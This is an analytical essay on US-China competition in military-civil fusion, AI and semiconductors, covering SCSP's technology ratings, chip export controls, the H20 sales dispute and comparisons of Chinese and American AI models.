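Tobin, Goldman and Kurata look at what China can now produce, while Ding looks at how closely the civilian and military sectors are connected, so their findings need not conflict. A country with enormous factories and a large state arms industry can build a powerful military even if those connections are poor, and the United States can have much better connections and still lack shipyards. Ding's finding does not make the *Fujian* any less of a threat, but it undermines the idea that China has an unusual talent for fusion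 and makes fusion a less likely explanation for China's military rise.

His four channels also help to sort the case studies. The shipyard is an example of shared facilities, the WuXi papers are shared research, and the military-linked funds are investment. Each example shows that a channel exists, but finding out how much flows through it requires counting. A comparison with the United States is useful because every large military draws on civilian industry to some extent. However, a national comparison can hide a single industry, such as shipbuilding, where military and civilian work are closely connected.

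The most detailed count for AI comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 public notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. They found 1,560 winners and looked closely at the 338 that won at least two contracts, after crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organizations.

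Nearly three-quarters of the 338 organizations were "nontraditional vendors", companies that report no state ownership. Two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010. They won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. But state-owned companies won $242.9 million, compared with $100.8 million for the nontraditional vendors, and their average contract was worth more than four times as much. Of the 15 organizations with the most contracts, 11 were state-owned companies or research institutions with ties to the defense sector.

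McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether fusion policy caused this pattern. They also caution that their data exclude classified contracts. More than a quarter of the notices give no value, and the rest add up to only $535.5 million, a very small part of China's military spending. Some "nontraditional" companies probably have hidden ties to the state. The one with the most contracts, iFlytek Digital, used to belong to the speech-recognition company iFlytek, whose executives still had a stake in it after the sale.

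Still, this is better evidence for Tobin's side than most of the case studies, because it shows that a number of young civilian companies sell AI to the military. These companies bid for public contracts because they want the business, which suggests a more ordinary process than the coercion and concealment that Tobin and colleagues emphasize. Without comparable figures from before 2015, or from the United States, nobody can tell from this study whether China is unusually good at attracting such companies.

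### What this means for controls on civilian buyers

Washington already restricts some sales to civilian customers because of military-civil fusion. In 2018 the Department of Energy stopped the state-owned China General Nuclear Power Group from buying American technology for civilian reactors, partly because it feared the Chinese military would get it. If Tobin and colleagues are right that Beijing has erased the boundary between the military and civilian sectors, it makes sense to treat every Chinese buyer this way. But a general ban would cost American companies many sales that would never have helped the Chinese military if Ding is right that sharing between the sectors is limited.

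The procurement study complicates both positions. The vast majority of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions in it are not under US sanctions, so a blacklist of well-known arms makers misses many actual suppliers. Adding names would help, but only for companies whose contracts can be found. An article in the security magazine War on the Rocks describes how robots from the Chinese company Unitree appeared in a military training exercise with rifles and rocket launchers attached. Unitree said in August 2025 that it was a civilian company and that third parties had made the changes. The article accepts this, and argues that the party can steer the military to a company's products without an order, a classified contract or the company's consent.

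The average amount of sharing therefore matters less for some goods than for others. The US imposed its 2022 chip controls after American semiconductor technology was found in a supercomputer that China used to develop hypersonic missiles. A few diverted shipments of technology like that can do serious harm, so it is reasonable to restrict civilian buyers even if most are honest. If a product helps an army only in large quantities, or China can easily buy it elsewhere, Ding's result is a good argument for leaving civilian trade alone unless there is evidence against the particular buyer. McFaul and colleagues also want controls based on evidence, so that harmless research with Chinese partners can continue.

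### Recognize, retool, reindustrialize

The first of Tobin and colleagues' three closing recommendations is to recognize fusion as part of a "systems rivalry" between the party and the democracies. They prefer "rivalry" to "competition", the usual term in Washington, because it does not imply shared rules or a level playing field, and they note that the European Union called China a "systemic rival" in 2019. They also want analysts to look for weaknesses in China's system that democracies can exploit, such as poor information and dependence on foreign technology. Studies like Ding's would help, since a channel that works badly is one such weakness.

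Tobin and colleagues propose that the United States first limit economic ties that affect critical infrastructure, national resilience and the ability to fight a war. The White House could appoint an economic security "czar" to write a national strategy, coordinate export controls and sanctions, and work with allies on shared threat assessments. They also want to close a gap in research security, where current rules focus on technology transfer and often overlook knowledge from basic research, which can reach the Chinese military through seemingly harmless scientific collaborations.

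The third recommendation, to reindustrialize, depends least on whether fusion works. China's capacity to build ships and drones would matter in a long war even if Xi's commission had contributed nothing to it. The authors think the United States can use its strengths in software and AI, along with robotics and 3-D printing, to rebuild its industrial base in a new form. They would invest heavily in strategic sectors and help factories adopt these technologies faster.

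## Comparing the two countries: the risk that Beijing gains an edge in AI and chips

Tobin, Goldman and Kurata's plan to rebuild American industry with software depends on the United States staying ahead in AI. In August 2024, Tobin and colleagues wrote that the American lead was growing. Six months later, Tobin told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that China was making "fast progress" in AI. SCSP, where Tobin, Goldman and Kurata had all worked, had rated the field as contested since 2022.

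### How SCSP rated the two countries

SCSP published its first ratings in *Harnessing the New Geometry of Innovation* (2022), a report by its Platforms Panel. The report does not list Tobin as a contributor. The panel compared the two countries in twelve technologies. It put the United States ahead in internet platforms, synthetic biology, biopharmaceuticals, quantum computing and fusion energy, and China ahead in 5G, advanced batteries and commercial drones. It called AI, semiconductors, advanced manufacturing and next-generation networks contested.

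For each technology, the staff chose measures that seemed to suit it, gathered the data and decided whether either country had a clear advantage. They also judged which way the competition was moving and rated their confidence in each verdict. They were less confident when they had to use a proxy, such as patents instead of finished products. The panel wrote that an assessment is "ultimately a judgment", and recalled the American bomber and missile "gaps" of the Cold War, which turned out not to exist.

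That left a lot of room for judgment on AI. The panel found the United States ahead in chip design, new algorithms and top researchers. In 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted 1,431 American papers and 411 Chinese ones. China was ahead in patent citations and some kinds of data, but much of that data came from surveillance cameras and might be less useful outside computer vision. The panel gave no weights for these factors, and another analyst could have called the result an American lead. The meaning of "contested" is also unclear. The main text places the contested fields "on a knife's edge", while the appendix says the race need not be that close for a field to be rated contested.

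Semiconductors were contested for a different reason: neither country made the most advanced chips. Companies in Taiwan and South Korea made them with equipment from the Netherlands and Japan. The panel left allies out of its comparison, although American export controls depend heavily on their cooperation.

In October 2024, *Mind the Gaps* (Lin and Armstrong, 2024) revised three of SCSP's twelve ratings but left those for AI and chips unchanged. SCSP therefore still rated AI as contested two months after three of its staff had described a growing American lead. SCSP's full update, *Welcome to the Arena* (2025), followed in January. It changed the rating for chips to an American lead and the rating for manufacturing to a Chinese lead, both with high confidence. It still rated AI as contested, although its key findings list AI among the fields in which the United States "maintains leadership".

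Part of the disagreement is probably about what to count. Tobin and colleagues relied mainly on American control of advanced chips, while SCSP also looked at patents, publications and the number of companies developing models. In 2026 SCSP introduced a Tech Scorecard, which its *Project Overview* divides into innovation, industrial capacity, markets, talent and national leverage. SCSP describes the method as standardized and repeatable, which should make it easier to see why a rating has changed, but choosing the weights still requires judgment.

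### Factories as an advantage in AI

Tobin's February 2025 testimony is mostly about manufacturing, which she calls China's main strategic advantage. She argues that AI is moving into physical industry, where software increasingly directs machines and assembly lines. The country that controls production can influence how a technology develops, which inventions reach mass production and who gets access to them. Beijing is now trying to dominate the tools of production as well, including robots and machinery. If it succeeds, other countries will need Chinese equipment to use their own AI in industry.

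China's share of the world's gross manufacturing output rose from about 9 percent in 2001 to 35 percent in 2020, when the American share was 12 percent. Gross output counts a component again each time it goes into another factory's product, which raises the share of countries with long domestic supply chains, but China would be far ahead on any measure. Chinese factories made 363,000 industrial robots in 2021. By 2023 China was installing more robots than the rest of the world combined, and by early 2024 Chinese companies were meeting more than half of domestic demand. Only 12 percent of American factories use advanced robotics. China still led in robot installations in 2026, according to *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026), a *Fortune* article about Stanford University's annual AI Index.

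None of this has much to do with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Training them takes data centers, advanced chips, electricity, data and skilled researchers. A country could lead the world in industrial robots and still lack the chips to train a frontier model. The China analyst Kyle Chan told a House committee in written testimony in April 2026 that the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything came down to computing power and the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

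Tobin's argument works better as a claim about who benefits from AI once it exists. Models spread quickly, and Chinese companies give many of theirs away. Alibaba's Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world. Factories, suppliers and experienced engineers are much harder to copy. If good models become cheap everywhere, the country that can build things with them has the scarcer asset. In a 2026 report, JPMorganChase describes China as betting that widespread adoption and AI in physical systems will matter more than having the best model.

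But a country can have many robots without using AI well. SCSP's January 2025 update cites Chinese state-affiliated figures for 2022 in which only 37 percent of manufacturers had reached a basic level of digitalization, and 4 percent had leading-edge capabilities. AI could entrench China's advantage or, as Tobin hopes, erode it, depending on which country's factories adopt AI faster. Tobin's testimony has good figures on robots but none on the use of AI in factories, the evidence most important to her argument.

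### "A speed bump, not a moat"

Tobin's policy plan has three parts. "Promote" means finishing the work of the CHIPS Act, helping small manufacturers modernize and training more workers. "Pushback" covers export controls, trade barriers and limits on investment. One proposal is a "presumption of subsidy", under which Chinese companies in strategic sectors would have to prove they receive no state support to qualify for lower trade barriers. "Pooling" would create a two-track trading system, with preferences for trusted democracies and strict limits on trade with rivals.

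Export controls belong to the second part of the plan, and Tobin makes modest claims for them. They are "a speed bump, not a moat", useful because they give the United States and its allies time to rebuild. Their value therefore depends on whether the rest of the plan puts that time to use.

The obvious objection to the controls in February 2025 was that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released a model close to the best American ones. Tobin replied that DeepSeek had used advanced American chips, some of which Washington had restricted only in October 2023. She argued that developers would keep needing more computing power, so the controls should have more effect over time if officials enforced them. She quoted DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who had said that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips, not money.

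Liang had no obvious reason to exaggerate the effect of American policy, so the quotation is good evidence that the controls hurt, but it doesn't show that they hurt enough to preserve an American lead. Tobin's explanation is also hard to test, because she can credit the controls if Chinese companies do badly and, if they do well, point to chips they bought before the rules changed or obtained through weak enforcement.

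The testimony's most practical proposals concern enforcement. Tobin wants the government to update the rules regularly and give enforcement agencies more resources, including AI systems that would help officials spot suspicious trade. She also wants it to work with industry on technical measures against smuggling and set up a whistleblower program modeled on the one at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. Smuggling leaves few public traces, and employees of distributors and data centers may know things that customs records do not show.

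Tobin would also replace blacklists of particular companies with controls on China as a whole, in cooperation with Japan and the Netherlands. A blacklisted company can buy through a subsidiary or a new firm. A country-wide rule removes the need to identify the real customer. The military procurement study by McFaul and colleagues supports her, because most of the nontraditional vendors it identified were not under American sanctions. Even with a country-wide rule, chips could still reach China through buyers elsewhere.

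### The dispute over the H20

In April 2025, the Trump administration banned exports to China of the H20, a cut-down chip that Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, made for the Chinese market. The administration allowed sales to resume that summer, and Nvidia and its competitor AMD reportedly agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales in China. Tobin and Matt Pottinger attacked the decision to resume sales in an August article for The Free Press, *Trump Just Handed China the Tools to Beat America in AI* (2025). They wanted Trump to halt all H20 sales, block more advanced chips designed for China and close the remaining loopholes.

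They mainly argue that chips were the clearest American advantage and that China badly needed more of them. They write that H20s were instrumental in DeepSeek's success, and that an executive at the Chinese company Tencent expected the ban to widen the American lead. Transformer's *Donald Trump is making Chinese AI great again*, published the same month, cites an *Economist* report that the bottleneck for China's AI industry was chips for inference, which means running a trained model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Trump's Misguided Chips Deal With China* (2025) said the United States had nearly 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing resources, but warned that most of the capacity needed for the 2030s did not yet exist.

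Pottinger and Tobin also raise military use. Procurement records show that the Chinese military tried to buy Nvidia chips for weapons systems, including robot dogs. But an army needs relatively few chips for robot dogs and may get them despite a ban. The stronger argument for a ban is that it limits the total computing power available to Chinese developers, who would need to smuggle very large numbers of chips to make up the difference, which is harder to do.

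One of the administration's two replies came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Pottinger and Tobin respond by citing Nortel and Lucent, Western telecoms companies that relied on the Chinese market until Huawei absorbed their expertise and displaced them. This is a fair warning about dependence on Chinese customers, though a company that sells finished chips gives away less know-how than one that shares designs or builds factories with a Chinese partner. Pottinger and Tobin's comparison with the American-made airliners that terrorists hijacked on September 11 does not strengthen the warning.

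Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and members of Trump's staff also argued that sales would reduce Huawei's incentive to make better chips. Pottinger and Tobin reply that Beijing has sought technological self-reliance since the founding of the People's Republic, and that China made its first transistor in 1956. That history shows Beijing would keep trying, but not how quickly it would succeed. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia may buy from Huawei instead, and Huawei can use that revenue to develop better chips.

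Soon after Trump approved the sales, Beijing questioned Nvidia about the safety of its chips. Pottinger and Tobin interpret this as pressure on the company to reveal its technology. Beijing may equally have wanted to protect Huawei by discouraging Chinese companies from buying H20s. If so, it was less desperate for them than the article suggests.

### Models and chips in 2026

Tobin's warning about fast Chinese progress has held up better than the earlier claim of a growing lead. In May 2023 the best American models led Chinese models by 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks, according to The Next Web's (2026) account of Stanford's AI Index. DeepSeek briefly matched the top American model in February 2025, the month of Tobin's testimony. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between pairs of answers, and the best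 Chinese model, from ByteDance, scored 1,464.

The Next Web converts this 39-point difference into a lead of less than three percent, but that percentage is not very informative because the scale has no meaningful zero. On a scale of this kind, a 39-point lead means users would choose the American model's answer about 56 times in 100, which is a small advantage. The scale measures which answers people prefer, and that may be a poor guide to how well a model does a long piece of technical work.

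In August 2026, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues judged in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study for the research firm Rhodium Group, that China had reached parity in AI models with the G7 countries and their partners. In December the strongest public models were still American, and the best Chinese ones were some months behind. Both descriptions can be right, because a few months hardly matter to a manufacturer who wants to automate a warehouse but could matter a great deal in cyberwarfare, where one new capability may be enough to break into a system.

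Goujon and colleagues found the G7 group dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing, and China dominant in raw materials and connected devices. They argue that Washington's focus on chips, models and cloud computing makes the United States look stronger than it is by leaving out the areas where China is strongest. Their findings support Tobin's emphasis on manufacturing. They also show how much the comparison depends on what counts as AI, which was also the problem with SCSP's ratings.

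The record on chip production is harder to judge. In 2022 SCSP cited a projection that China's share of world production would rise from 15 percent in 2020 to 24 percent in 2030, while America's fell from 12 percent to 10. The figures came from a 2020 study by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies and had an interest in showing what would happen without subsidies. Congress has since passed the CHIPS Act. By January 2025 SCSP was citing a forecast that the United States would make 28 percent of the most advanced logic chips in 2032, up from none in 2022, and another that China would make 39 percent of older types by 2027. Neither forecast covers total production, so they can't confirm or refute the 24 percent projection. They do suggest that total production is the wrong measure for AI, because China could greatly increase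 its share by making chips for cars and appliances and still be short of the ones that train models.

There is also more evidence that restricted technology is getting past the export controls. SCSP wrote in its January 2025 update that poor enforcement had limited their effect. In July 2025 the American company Cadence Design Systems pleaded guilty to export violations after its chip-design technology reached the Chinese military through a sanctioned organization. Such violations strengthen Tobin's case for better enforcement. They also mean that the controls have been weaker in practice than on paper, and nobody can judge the policy properly without knowing how many chips get through.

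### Substitution, competition and the language of a race

The most serious objection to the controls is that they help China replace American technology. Kennedy's research for CSIS found that American restrictions had clearly accelerated China's drive for self-reliance, and SCSP itself reported that Beijing was spending heavily on "designing out" American technology. *China Trends 24*, a study of China's chip policy by the French think tank Institut Montaigne, finds that Chinese experts care less about whether the United States can slow China than about which policies will make China self-reliant.

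Tobin's best reply is implied by her description of the controls as a speed bump. China was going to develop substitutes anyway, and the controls make that slower and more expensive. This argument is most convincing for the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips. China cannot buy them, and SCSP calls copying them a "herculean" task. The argument is less convincing for AI chips like the H20, which Huawei is already trying to replace. The controls could therefore succeed for several years and still leave the United States with a stronger competitor.

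Another objection is that China's AI industry is too competitive to fit Tobin's picture of a state-directed economy. SCSP itself credits universities, large companies such as Alibaba and Baidu, and a group of start-ups. The leading Chinese developer changed from DeepSeek to ByteDance in about a year, which suggests market competition more than state planning. This weakens the idea that Beijing chose the winners in AI, but does little to weaken the case for controls. A shortage of chips affects every Chinese developer, and the party can use a successful private company that it did nothing to create.

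Critics also say that talk of a race serves American companies and weakens safety rules. Commercial interests are certainly involved. Tobin's testimony cites an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and an article he wrote with Pottinger, both in favor of strong controls, which would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But Nvidia would profit from looser controls, so there are commercial interests on both sides, and they can't settle the question.

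The concern about safety rules is stronger. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had already warned in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* that whichever country led in key technologies would tip the balance of power. Pottinger and Tobin go further and write that leadership in AI will determine who controls the global economy and wins wars. If that is true, almost any rule that slows an American developer looks dangerous. In 2022 SCSP had listed heavy regulation as a threat to competitiveness. Tobin does not argue against safety rules in the testimony or the article, but she also does not explain how to protect them from this pressure.

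Tobin worries that a hostile government will gain the lead in AI and use it for military and economic power. The 2024 essay, the testimony and the Free Press article do not discuss the possibility that developers in any country could lose control of an AI system. SCSP wrote in its January 2025 update that AGI might arrive between 2025 and 2027, but the danger it described was disruption to whole sectors of the economy. A larger American lead might give developers more time to make their systems safe, but that would help only if they slowed down to use it. Tobin's plan uses the time to rebuild industry instead.
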